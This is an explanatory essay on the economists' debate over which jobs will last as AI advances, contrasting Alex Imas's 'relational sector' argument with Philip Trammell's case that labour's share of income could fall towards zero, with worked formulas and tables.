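# Which jobs will last as AI advances? The economists' debate and the case for a relational sector

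## The two questions economists are asking about AI and jobs

Economists have studied how automation affects work and pay for about two hundred years. AI has widened the subject because it can write, program, draw and analyse, and so reaches jobs that earlier machines did not. Economists disagree about which of those jobs will last. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, trace the disagreement to two disputes. The first is over how fast AI will improve and firms will adopt it, and the second is over how strongly and quickly the gains will create new work. In April 2026 Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, argued that as machines make most products cheap, spending and employment will move to a "relational sector", his term for goods and services that buyers value partly because a human is involved. His argument has drawn replies ever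 since.

Imas used the example of a doctor to explain the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Doctors spend much of their day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies, and some of it seeing patients. Suppose software takes over every task except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient through it. If patients will pay more to have a person do this than for a fully automated service, Imas counts the remaining work as relational, and the job survives in a new form. An economist can accept all this and still doubt the conclusion, because the clinic may need one doctor where it used to need five, or patients may come to prefer the machine. Patients may also still want the doctor but spend so much more on new machine-made treatments that doctors' pay shrinks to a tiny share of national income.

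The worry about the clinic's headcount is part of a near-term question about which occupations are growing or shrinking now, as AI takes over some of their tasks. The worry about national income is part of a long-run question about what people would still be paid to do if machines could do nearly everything, including consoling the patient. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using evidence about one question to answer the other.

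### Why evidence about today does not settle the long run

Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, revisits this prediction. Hinton was right about the technology, and the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators. Yet demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population is ageing, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

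So an occupation can grow even as a machine takes over one of its central tasks. Radiology is good evidence on the near-term question but very little on the long-run one, because radiologists kept their jobs by doing what the software did not do. They check a finding against the patient's history, judge how urgent it is, tell people about it and sign the report. If software could do those things too, radiologists might not keep their jobs.

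Rising pay can mislead in the same way. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that builders on American data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other sites. The economist, Pascual Restrepo, has modelled an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. In his model, when AI improves in sudden leaps, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn large premiums, which disappear once the machines catch up. We would therefore expect a boom for electricians whether their trade is safe for good or will eventually be little needed.

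History is a less reliable guide to AI's effect on jobs than it seems. David Ricardo, the classical economist, came to fear that the machines of the Industrial Revolution would put everybody out of work. Imas told Patel that machines did take the jobs Ricardo could see, but that he was wrong about employment overall, because the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now second only to its peak in 2000. Imas concludes only that economists forecast badly. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI and Imas's main opponent in the debate, added that the past may not repeat itself because no industry has yet automated anything completely. Owners of capital receive only about half the value of American computers and electronics when the labour that went into the machines is counted as well as final assembly. The record of high employment despite automation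 comes entirely from economies in which machines still needed people somewhere up the supply chain.

A long-run forecast is also little help in predicting what will happen next year. By 1920, telephone companies had the technology to replace switchboard operators, but they took until about 1940 to finish doing so. Someone who correctly predicted the end of the occupation could still have been wrong about the date by twenty years. Most of the operators found other work at lower pay.

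### The terms of the argument

Economists who study automation start by distinguishing tasks from jobs. In the words of Chicago Booth Review, "Reading a scan is a task. Radiology is a job." Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whose 2026 book *Messy Jobs* the magazine quotes, describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that have to go together. According to Princeton's notes on their work, they see the danger to workers in unbundling: once it becomes cheap to split up a job and hand the pieces to AI, little of the job remains, many more people can do it, and its pay collapses.

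It also matters which tasks are automated. Imas's April essay, *What will be scarce?*, cites two cases from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software removed the simpler part of a bookkeeping clerk's work. The remaining work was more specialised, so wages rose and fewer people qualified. Inventory systems removed the harder part of a warehouse worker's job, which opened it to more people and lowered the pay.

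Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a worker, as when automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators. Augmentation means that a machine helps a worker who still does the task. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of looking up a cited article, which used to require a walk to the library stacks. It now takes a moment at a desk, so the blogger checks many more of them.

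Two things are substitutes if having more of one lowers what people will pay for the other, and complements if having more of one raises it. A piano is a complement to a pianist, while a player piano, which plays itself from a roll of punched paper, is a substitute for one. Much of the optimism about AI rests on the idea that it will complement workers. David Deming, a labour economist and the dean of Harvard College, points out in *Management skills are real and measurable*, an episode of his podcast, that if a firm automates most of a process and one step still needs a person, that step becomes more valuable. Everything the machines produce must pass through it. He adds that nobody knows whether such work will pay well.

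The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and companies. It has stayed near 60 per cent through two centuries of mechanisation, though economists dispute whether it has slipped in the past few decades. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. If machines raise a country's income from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share drops from 60 to 10 per cent, workers' income rises from 60 to 100 and owners' income rises from 40 to 900. Many disagreements about whether AI will be "bad for workers" arise because one person is thinking of workers' total income and the other of their share.

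Income elasticity measures how fast spending on a good grows as income grows. If a family's income rises by 10 per cent and it spends 3 per cent more on groceries and 15 per cent more in restaurants, the elasticities are 0.3 and 1.5. As income rises, goods with an elasticity below 1, like groceries here, take a smaller share of the budget, and goods above 1 take a larger one. Two of the optimists make claims about elasticity that differ more than they seem to. Adam Ozimek, chief advocate of what he calls the "human touch", suggests in EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that it is a normal good, one that people buy more of as they get richer. That requires only an elasticity above zero. Imas's argument depends on human services having a higher elasticity than the things machines make, because people can buy more of a good every year and still spend a shrinking share of their budget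 on it.

### Three meanings of a durable job

People who say a job will last may mean that machines cannot do it, that automating it won't be worthwhile, or that buyers want a human to do it. These three claims would be false under different conditions.

A job that is safe only because machines cannot do it stops being safe once they can. Deming, writing on his blog forklightning, thinks people have an edge in dealing with other people because they learn about an individual from very little information. In one experiment he cites, players had to signal which of two restaurants they preferred by their route across a grid. Sixty per cent of people chose a subtle signal, such as first taking a single step the wrong way, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and Deming allows that newer models may already do better. He expects people to lose their outright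 lead in social tasks some day.

Deming's deeper argument concerns what is worth automating. He develops it in the podcast episode *What happens when machines are better than people at literally everything?*, named after his opening question. The argument rests on comparative advantage, Ricardo's principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even when one of them is better at all of it. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce ten units of research or two of counselling, and a person can produce one unit of either. The AI gives up five units of research for each unit of counselling, while the person gives up only one, so it is more efficient to leave the counselling to the person. This reasoning requires the AI's time to be scarce. Deming concedes that it would break down if anyone could run unlimited copies at no cost, because AI could then do the counselling without doing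 any less research.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy based on that scarcity. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. Computing power goes to bottleneck work, such as fusion energy and defence against asteroids. Some supplementary work may stay with humans for good, and Lichtenberg's candidates include hospitality, customer support, design and academic economics. But wages settle at what it would cost to reproduce the work with computers, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

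Ozimek and Imas ask whether customers value having a person do the job. Hotels and bars still hire pianists more than a century after the player piano made them technically unnecessary, and Ozimek's explanation is that listeners prefer a human player. Imas compared people with horses when he spoke to Patel. A horse was an input, and nobody minded when lorries replaced it. The relational argument works only if replacing the human lowers the value of what the customer gets, in enough jobs to matter. Imas therefore sorts occupations quite differently from someone ranking them by difficulty. In an interview for Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, he said that doctors and teachers are about half relational and will become more so, while truck drivers may be replaced because nothing in their job depends on a human presence.

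Hospitality is on both Restrepo's and Imas's lists, but for different reasons, which have different consequences for a hotel receptionist's pay. If guests regard a machine's service as the same as a person's, the receptionist's pay cannot stay above the cost of the machine, which falls as computing gets cheaper. If guests regard it as different and worse, the machine's cost still affects the receptionist's pay but doesn't limit it in this way. Ozimek himself notes that cinemas dropped their live musicians once films had sound, because people who prefer a human may still choose a product that is better or cheap enough.

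Whether a job is durable in this last sense depends on the customers, so studying the work itself will not reveal it. Imas told Patel that the necessary data do not exist. For each occupation, researchers would have to ask what people would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and what they would pay for the same service if a person still did one of the tasks.

### The debate in 2026

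Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, published his post on February 9, 2026, the same day as the accompanying podcast, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026). He had in mind that if customers will always want some human work, the government can top up the wages of those who do it. Trammell replied to the general idea on March 27 with Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He grants that a taste for human-made things could in principle keep the labour share high, but argues that it probably will not.

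Imas's essay followed on April 14. He holds a chair in behavioural science, economics and applied AI, and has spent much of his career studying how people decide what things are worth to them, according to Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026). His claim is about where spending and jobs go in rich countries as machine-made goods get cheap, and he accepts that labour's share of income may fall. Trammell replied in the comments that Imas's argument leaves out the new products AI will create.

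Imas announced on May 8 that he was joining Google DeepMind, Blockchain News reports, and he was its Director of AGI Economics when Patel interviewed him and Trammell in June. The appointment is relevant to a criticism from the economics blogger Noah Smith, who regards the human touch as an AI company's sales pitch. Imas had published the essay more than three weeks before announcing the job. In the interview, the two economists agreed on a good deal, including that machines will one day make some goods with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain. Trammell kept to his forecast for the labour share but said it could go either way.

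In July, Deming wrote on forklightning that Imas and his critics were all arguing about demand, or whether customers will keep paying for work done by people. He said nobody could settle this because nobody knows what future customers will want, and he preferred to ask what people will be relatively good at supplying.

In October, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann directly tested demand for human involvement in production by setting up a small market in computer games. Their paper, *Creative destruction* (2026), cites Imas's essay among the sources of the idea that buyers want this involvement. Telling buyers that a person had designed a game did not raise what they would pay. However, the players spent about a minute on each game and never met its designer, a very different situation from a patient hearing a diagnosis.

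## Theory: how rising incomes could move work into the relational sector

Imas's argument has five steps. First, AI makes commodities cheap, where a commodity is a product that buyers value for itself, regardless of who or what made it. Second, cheap commodities leave households with more money for other things, so real incomes rise. Third, as people get richer, they shift their spending towards goods with a high income elasticity. Fourth, relational goods have a high income elasticity. Fifth, jobs move to where the spending goes. Most of this comes from the economics of structural change, the study of how work moves between farming, manufacturing and services as countries grow richer. Imas's own contribution is the fourth step, which he defends with psychology as well as economics.

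### The farm precedent

In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2 per cent are. Automation let each farmer produce far more, and food prices fell. But people can eat only so much, so as they grew richer they spent a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved to factories and later to services. Farming became a smaller part of the economy while producing more than ever. Imas expects the same to happen to whatever AI automates.

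The precedent is good evidence that the rest of the economy can absorb nearly all of a sector's workers, but weaker evidence about where they go. Factories hired former farm workers because machines could not yet do the work, not because customers valued having a person do it. Imas told Patel it was not obvious that the money people saved would go to services rather than to more automated goods. To explain why it did, he relies on a study of how spending changes with income.

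### Measuring what richer people buy

Economists have two explanations for the long rise of services. One is a price effect. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but a shirt takes a fraction of the time to make, so haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts. If people keep buying both, haircuts take up more of their budget. The other is an income effect. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their budget on restaurant meals and schooling and a smaller share on shirts, even if prices don't change. Economists call such preferences nonhomothetic.

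Older models assumed preferences under which the income effect fades. People must first cover basic needs such as food, and once they are well past that point, their budget shares settle down. Economists disagree about how well such preferences fit the data. *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data* (Alder et al.) describes one study in which they match the American economy since the Second World War, and another in which they fit data going back to 1870 poorly. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), the study on which Imas relies, used preferences under which the income effect never fades and estimated the size of that effect from two kinds of data.

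Comin and colleagues took their household data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1999 to 2010 and sorted spending into food eaten at home, manufactured goods such as cars and clothes, and services. They compared richer and poorer households in the same region, allowing for age, household size and the number of earners. Because spending in a single quarter is a noisy measure of how well off a family is, they corrected for the noise using the family's annual income. For the average household, the elasticity was 0.37 for food at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. The pattern was about as strong among households above the median income as among those below it, and survey data from India, a far poorer country, gave similar results.

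The country data covered 39 economies, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, for an average of 42 years each. The analysis used the number of workers in each sector and compared each country only with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries could not drive the result. Services again had the highest elasticity and farming the lowest.

These results support Imas's claim that richer people shift their spending in a predictable direction. They do not measure demand for relational goods, because the services in the household data include rent and utilities along with health care and restaurant meals. When Comin and colleagues split the economy into ten sectors, they found that income elasticity varied widely within services. *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, a study of the post-war American economy, likewise attributes some puzzling behaviour of the services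 sector to its mix of industries.

### The formula and a worked example

Comin and colleagues derive an equation for how a household divides its money between any two kinds of goods. They write it in logarithms. Undoing these, and putting in relational goods and commodities as the two kinds, gives:

relational spending ÷ commodity spending = constant × (relative price)^(1−σ) × (real consumption)^((1−σ) × elasticity gap)

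The constant stands for tastes. The relative price is the price of relational goods divided by the price of commodities, and real consumption is an index of how well off the household is after adjusting for prices. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people swap one kind of good for the other. If the relative price rises by 1 per cent, the relative quantity they buy falls by σ per cent. The elasticity gap is the difference between two fixed numbers, one for each kind of good, that determine how demand responds as people get richer.

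Suppose that relational goods take 30 per cent of spending, so that the ratio on the left is 30 to 70, or 0.43. Let σ be 0.5 and the gap 1. A fourfold rise in the relative price multiplies the ratio by 4^0.5, or 2, which raises the relational share to about 46 per cent. A fourfold rise in real consumption, with no change in relative prices, has the same effect. If both happen, the ratio quadruples to 1.71 and the share reaches about 63 per cent.

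When σ is below 1, a rise in the relative price of relational goods increases their share of spending. People buy fewer of them relative to commodities, but the relative quantity falls proportionally less than the price rises.

The numbers in the example are illustrative, and the gap of 1 is somewhat high. Comin and colleagues estimate a gap between services and manufactured goods of 0.65 to 0.85 in their main household results and 0.17 to 0.37 across countries. The table repeats the exercise with one pair of estimates from each set of results, using the figures for services in place of relational goods and those for manufactured goods in place of commodities.

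| Values used | σ | Elasticity gap | Share after income rises fourfold | Share after relative price rises fourfold | Share after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.5 | 1 | 46% | 46% | 63% |
| US households | 0.26 | 0.65 | 45% | 54% | 70% |
| 39 countries | 0.50 | 0.21 | 33% | 46% | 50% |

All three cases start from a relational share of 30 per cent. With the cross-country values, a fourfold rise in income alone barely moves that share. Imas expects the relational sector would grow even if every sector automated at the same rate, because richer households want more of it. On these numbers that is true, but the growth could be small.

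The elasticity gap stays constant in the model, but the income elasticities fall as the relational sector's share grows, because spending on a sector that already takes most of the budget cannot keep growing much faster than the budget itself. In the illustration, the income elasticity of relational goods starts at about 1.27 and falls to about 1.11 when their share reaches 63 per cent. Comin and colleagues find the same pattern across countries. In 2000 the elasticity for services was 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands, where services were already a large part of the economy.

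Forecasting a world with advanced AI also means applying the model to incomes far above those in the data. The model assumes that income effects never fade, which fits the incomes Comin and colleagues could observe but may not hold at higher ones. If the assumption held forever and the list of sectors never changed, a single sector would in most cases end up with nearly all the spending.

### How much of the past shift was due to income

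Imas writes that income effects explain over 75 per cent of structural change and price effects only about a quarter. The share attributed to income effects differs between accounts of the study. It is over 73 per cent in the June 2020 version and over 80 in the summary by Comin and colleagues on Lashkari's website. In Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021), Comin puts it at over 90. The abstract published in *Econometrica* gives no percentage and attributes "the bulk" of the change to income effects.

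The 73 per cent comes from dividing the employment changes that the model predicts within countries into price effects and income effects. Price effects account for 2 per cent of the predicted change in farm jobs relative to manufacturing jobs. For service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs, they account for 27 per cent, which leaves 73 per cent for income. The model fits the services data less closely, with predictions of jobs relative to manufacturing that vary 57 per cent as much as the real data, compared with 97 per cent for farming. In the richer countries of the OECD, which Imas's argument is about, price effects account for 36 per cent of the predicted shift into services.

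Estimates of how much income matters relative to prices also depend on the preferences an economist assumes. Timo Boppart found that the two contributed about equally to the growth of services in the post-war United States. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result partly to his demand system, in which buyers respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows. They reran the comparison on simulated data and concluded that this feature by itself gives prices a larger role.

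Even if the 73 per cent figure is right about the past, it need not apply to AI. Income accounted for most of the shift in these countries because incomes changed far more than relative prices did. The estimated difference in how spending on services and on manufactured goods responds to income is small, so a given percentage change in income shifts spending much less than the same percentage change in relative price. If AI makes commodities cheap very quickly while the price of human services holds up, prices could account for more of the shift than they did in the twentieth century.

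### Baumol's cost disease, and when prices work the other way

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that services whose productivity grows slowly tend to become more expensive relative to everything else. A school cannot easily teach more children per teacher each year, but it must pay enough to keep its teachers from leaving for industries where output per worker is rising. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and governments that pay for schools and hospitals usually regard it as a problem. Imas, following an argument by Saffron Huang, calls it "a feature, not a bug" when the worry is jobs, because the rising price of human services keeps people employed in providing them.

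The worked example shows why the price of relational goods would probably have to rise. Its figures imply that a household that ends up spending 63 per cent of its budget on them buys about 7.6 times as much of them as before. If 30 per cent of all workers start in relational work, the relational workforce can grow to at most about 3.3 times its size, even if everyone else joins it. Either each provider serves more people or the price rises until demand matches the hours available. With σ below 1, the higher price would push the relational share up further. Relational workers would benefit, but their customers would get fewer of the extra lessons and appointments they wanted.

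For the price to stay high once machines can do the work, customers must go on preferring a human.

Imas's argument also needs σ to be below 1, and the evidence from broad sectors may be misleading here. Comin and colleagues find low values for σ, as expected, because households cannot easily replace food with haircuts. A human tutor and an AI tutor are much closer alternatives. If σ were 2 between the human and machine versions of a service, a fourfold rise in the relative price of the human version would cut its share of spending from 30 per cent to just under 10. Something like this happened to hand-weavers, whose cloth was a fairly close substitute for factory cloth.

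Imas thinks the decline of the artisans is consistent with his view. Most households were poor, he argues, and a machine-made shirt or chair met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the cost. Once the basic version is cheap enough and people are rich enough, he thinks, they can again choose goods based on who made them. The income effect would then have to outweigh a price effect that favored the machine-made version. That could happen, but we can't infer that it will from the rise of services over the past century.

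### From spending to jobs

In the model of Comin and colleagues, each sector pays a fixed share of its revenue to workers, so its employment rises and falls with spending on what it produces. If spending on services doubles relative to spending on manufacturing, employment in services also doubles relative to employment in manufacturing.

AI would upset this assumption. Firms that automate the production of commodities pay out less of their revenue in wages, so workers would leave them faster than spending does. This supports Imas's prediction that the remaining jobs will be relational. But relational businesses can also automate. The doctor's clinic might take a larger share of household budgets and still employ fewer people. Imas replied to Trammell that once the routine tasks have gone, the human part becomes the main thing the customer is buying, and the service improves because staff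 can concentrate on it. These are good reasons to think people would pay for the remaining work, but the number of workers would still depend on how many hours of it customers wanted.

There is some direct evidence that spending by richer households moves jobs. Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2026) observe in *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* that sectors where demand rises strongly with income employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers and relatively few in between. Rising incomes therefore create jobs at both ends of the skill range. By their estimate, this channel explains 26 per cent of the increase in high-skilled workers' share of American working hours between 1980 and 2016, and 51 per cent of the increase for low-skilled workers. On its own, it would have raised the relative wages of low-skilled workers by about twice as much as they rose, so other forces must have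 held those wages down.

### Why desire might not run out

Food lost its share of spending because appetites have a limit. If the desire for human-made things has a similar limit, relational goods would lose their share too. Imas thinks it has no limit, or a very distant one. He explains this with the French thinker René Girard's idea of mimetic desire, in which people want things partly because other people want them, and want them more when the others cannot have them.

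A desire of this sort is comparative. One or two coats are enough for somebody who wants to be warm, but somebody who wants a better coat than the neighbours can go on wanting indefinitely, because the neighbours are buying coats too. Imas finds the same idea in Hobbes, who believed that people compete for "eminence" over others, and in Rousseau, who distinguished the instinct for self-preservation from the need to feel superior. He also takes an example from the critic Dave Hickey, the Armani suit, which nobody buys to keep warmer. Machines could copy its look, but the high-end versions still involve a good deal of handwork because the handwork is part of their value.

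Imas and the economist Kristof Madarasz have built a formal model of this idea, in which a person's desire for a good grows with the number of others who want it but can't have it. Buyers tend to see anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible, so owning it feels less exclusive. Imas bases both points on experiments in which people bid real money. If he is right, exclusivity makes up more of what people pay for as they grow richer, and human makers are better placed than AI to supply it.

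But people can also satisfy comparative desire by buying exclusive things, such as a beachfront house or an old master painting, which creates hardly any work. Imas acknowledges that land, energy, computing power and other things in limited supply may absorb a lot of income. He does not explain why people seeking status would spend their money on a tailor rather than a beachfront house.

### Nurses and teachers

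Imas says his argument extends well beyond art and luxury. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers, clergy, guides and hospitality staff, and he estimates that the more relational parts of the American economy employ nearly 50 million people. Most of those people provide care, teaching or hospitality, and far fewer are artists or tailors.

Patients value a nurse's attention and reassurance. Exclusivity may make a bidder want a print more, but a patient does not value a nurse more because the next ward has none. In the interview with Patel, Imas described the desire for empathy, connection and dealing with another person as a preference separate from scarcity.

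That is a plausible motive, and probably a stronger one than exclusivity for most people most of the time. But it needs a separate explanation of why demand would keep growing, because people can compete for status indefinitely, while a patient eventually has enough reassurance. Spending on care could still rise for a long time through better quality, such as longer appointments, smaller classes, or a carer who visits every day instead of twice a week. Most people could use a lot more of this than they can now afford. Customers have limited time, however, and Imas accepts that this puts some ceiling on demand.

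Teaching involves both motives. Parents want someone who knows their child, and some also compete for places at sought-after schools, partly because other children cannot get in. But that exclusivity comes from the limited number of places, so a school could preserve it with fewer teachers.

The two parts of Imas's case apply to different occupations. His reason for thinking that desire will not run out applies best to handmade and exclusive goods, which employ few people. For care and teaching, where most of the jobs are, the better support is the finding that richer households spend more on services. But that finding comes from a time when machines could not do this work.

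### The jobs Imas names, and the limits of his claim

Imas expects the durable jobs to be those in which the human element is the product. He lists nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, boutique fitness instructors, personal chefs, bespoke tailors, craft brewers, live performers and spiritual guides, along with much other care and hospitality work. He also includes emerging occupations, such as experience designers, community curators, artists who collaborate with AI, and certifiers who vouch for where a product came from. He says others do not exist yet, just as six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. He regards monitoring AI systems and prompt engineering (writing instructions for them) as transitional, because they belong to the automated sector.

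Readers often object that not everyone can be an artist. Imas answers that a worker need only be "the person whose involvement makes the product feel like it was made for ...". This is a fair reply for childcare or hospitality. Craft brewing is a less obvious fit, because most drinkers never meet the brewer and the beer also has to compete on taste.

In his account, a tailor or a teacher may still work for a company that keeps part of what the customer pays. He is not confident that the argument extends to poor countries. The move into relational work depends on rising incomes, but many developing economies have grown by making commodities for richer countries, and AI would make those commodities cheap. He calls their prospects more complicated and potentially more worrying.

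The worked example also shows how relational work could grow while labour's share of income falls, a possibility Imas accepts. Suppose, leaving investment aside, that workers now receive 60 per cent of spending on every kind of product. Relational goods then grow from 30 to 63 per cent of spending, and workers still receive 60 per cent of that, but they come to receive nothing from spending on commodities. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to about 38 per cent. Imas expects it to stay well above zero because he expects people to keep spending much of their money on relational goods.

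## Theory: why the labour share could fall towards zero all the same

In his essay for Forethought, Trammell forecasts that labour's share of income will probably approach zero once machines can do everything people can, a much larger fall than Imas expects. Standard models of automation imply the same, because if machines can do all our work and vastly outnumber us, their owners will collect nearly all the income. Trammell thinks this reasoning is too quick, because it leaves out what he calls human-intrinsic goods, which by definition only a human can provide, such as a concert by human performers. So he first shows how labour's share could stay high, with his own argument, which does not rely on status or exclusivity.

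His forecast is about labour's share of income, and he thinks wages themselves could well rise. He also says it would make little practical difference if labour's share settled below 5 per cent, or if it stayed higher only because of a few star entertainers. In both cases the wages of nearly everybody would together be a tiny part of the economy.

### How a mild taste can take over the budget

Suppose people want only two things, machine-made goods and human services, and that the satisfaction they get from them is:

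utility = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of machine goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people can live very well without human services. K can grow without limit as machines multiply, but there is at most one worker per person, so L stays at 1 in this example.

The price people will pay for a good depends on its marginal utility, the benefit they would get from one more unit. This stays at e^−1, or about 0.37, for human services, but for machine goods it is 10e^−K, which shrinks quickly as K grows. Multiplying each marginal utility by the quantity people buy gives spending on that type of good. If no labour goes into the machine goods, labour's share of total spending is as follows.

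| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human services | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

People buy the same amount of human services in every row, and value them no more in the last row than in the first. But by the last row they have so many machine goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, just as water is cheap because it is plentiful and diamonds are expensive because they are scarce. When K is 10, human services provide about 6 per cent of people's satisfaction and take 99 per cent of their spending.

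The argument depends more on satisfaction from machine goods having a ceiling than on the exact formula. As satisfaction nears that ceiling, doubling the quantity of a good eventually cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, so total spending on the good falls.

Human services are also a luxury in this economy. When K is 5, people with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buy none, people on the average budget spend about half of theirs on human services, and the share approaches five-sixths for the very rich. Trammell therefore agrees with Imas that at any given time richer people spend a larger share of their money on other people's work.

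Trammell thinks standard models overlook this possibility because they lump everything the economy makes into a single "output", which can become either consumption or new machines at a fixed rate. Labour then keeps a high share only if it remains essential for making machines as well as for consumption. In his alternative, robots build robots without help, and people are needed only for some of the things consumers enjoy. Machines can then multiply very fast while human services stay scarce.

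### Other things that stay scarce

Everything in the table depends on human services being the only thing that stays scarce, but Trammell lists many other scarce things. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets will stay limited however many robots there are. So will patented products and new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. None of these is close to dominating the economy today, but neither is human performance. Mining is 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent.

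He also points to "contest goods", such as legal services, advertising, cybersecurity and weapons, where the aim is to have more than a rival. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but a side that stopped spending would fall behind. In the simplest case, doubling the supply halves the price, so total spending stays the same. If people spend a constant 1 on such contests, on the scale of the table, labour's share levels off at about 27 per cent instead of rising to 99.

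The share of the economy spent on a contest can also shrink or keep growing, depending on what decides the winner. If the strength of the evidence decides a case once both sides have good lawyers, extra lawyers are useless and the legal share shrinks. Military spending, by contrast, could grow until it took up the whole economy if the larger army always wins, because an extra weapon would never lose its value. Trammell does not estimate which contests are of which kind, so this argument is good evidence that labour's share won't approach 100 per cent, but it shows only that a fall to zero is possible.

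### Human services take time

Trammell argues that if people are valuable only for their human touch, customers will have to spend time with them to benefit, as they do at a concert, and that time will have better and better uses. Many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and would not switch back even if the Uber were free.

He adapts his formula to show this. Let L now be the fraction of the day a person spends on human services, and N the quality of the machine goods:

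utility = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

A whole day with people is worth 1, and a whole day with machine goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). If N is 2 and K is 0.5, the day with machine goods is worth 0.79, so the person spends the whole day with people. If K rises to 1, the day with machine goods is worth 1.26, so the person spends no time with people. Price has no effect on the choice, because the formula already treats human company as free.

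The switch is this abrupt only because the formula gives every hour with people the same value. Someone who values the first hour of company far more than the tenth would keep the first hour. A reader of the essay also objected to the taxi example, arguing that a driver is incidental to a ride, while a human is essential to much relational work.

The argument is strongest for entertainment, where one evening out displaces another. It also applies to some extent to meals and furniture, because people can only eat so much and have limited room. It is weaker for care, because a childminder frees up parents' time and a hospital patient gives up little by talking to a nurse.

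People could also contribute to a machine-made product without taking up any of the customer's time. Trammell doubts this would be worth much, and gives the example of a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch.

### New goods

The argument that Trammell pressed hardest on Imas is that machines will produce new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. In the table, people get tired of machine goods because the list of goods never changes. Trammell lets the list grow:

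utility = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

N now stands for the range of machine goods that exist, and it limits how much satisfaction they can provide. If K and N are both 10 and L is still 1, one more unit of machine goods is worth 0.37, the same as one more unit of human services. People consume ten units of machine goods and one of human services, so labour's share is one-eleventh, or 9 per cent. If K and N both rise to 100, labour's share falls to 1/101, or about 1 per cent. But if K rises to 100 and N stays at 10, it rises to 99 per cent.

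The same tenfold increase in machine output can therefore give labour almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how fast people or machines invent new things to want. Invention can grow more slowly than output and still keep labour's share steady. On the same formula, labour's share stays at 9 per cent if N rises from 10 to about 30 while K rises from 10 to 100. To keep it there as K rises from 100 to 1,000, N would have to rise nearly sixfold, to about 180. As the economy gets richer, invention has to come closer to matching the growth of output.

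Trammell offers Coca-Cola as an analogy. If the only soft drinks were Coke and 7Up, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while that of Coke stayed fixed, most spending on soft drinks would end up going to Coke. Coke even has an advantage over labour, because the company can choose the supply that earns it the most, as if every worker belonged to a single union that set everyone's hours. Yet Coca-Cola Original has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, because rivals invented other drinks instead of just making more 7Up.

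His other analogy is Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but a song would still take a singer just as long, so singers would end up with nearly all the spending. A thousand years of growth later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to the invention of cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

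These analogies are good evidence that a single old product rarely keeps its share of spending, but weaker evidence about human work in general, because people also made the new drinks, cars and phones. Trammell similarly compares the Mona Lisa, worth something like $900 million, with the film *The Da Vinci Code*, which took about $1.2 billion in today's money, but people also wrote the film and acted in it.

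Trammell recognises that labour has been the great exception to his pattern. Nobody has found a good substitute for the work of hairdressers, nurses and teachers. He thinks this is because machines cannot do what human minds and hands can, and that once they can, being human will be a weak advantage by itself. Drinkers will pay a little extra for champagne from Champagne or ale brewed by Trappist monks, but other drinks have taken most of the market. He grants that people may always prefer to watch humans play chess and football.

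People could also invent new human services. Trammell replies that the abilities of the human body and mind limit these services, while superintelligent machines could make a practically unlimited range of things.

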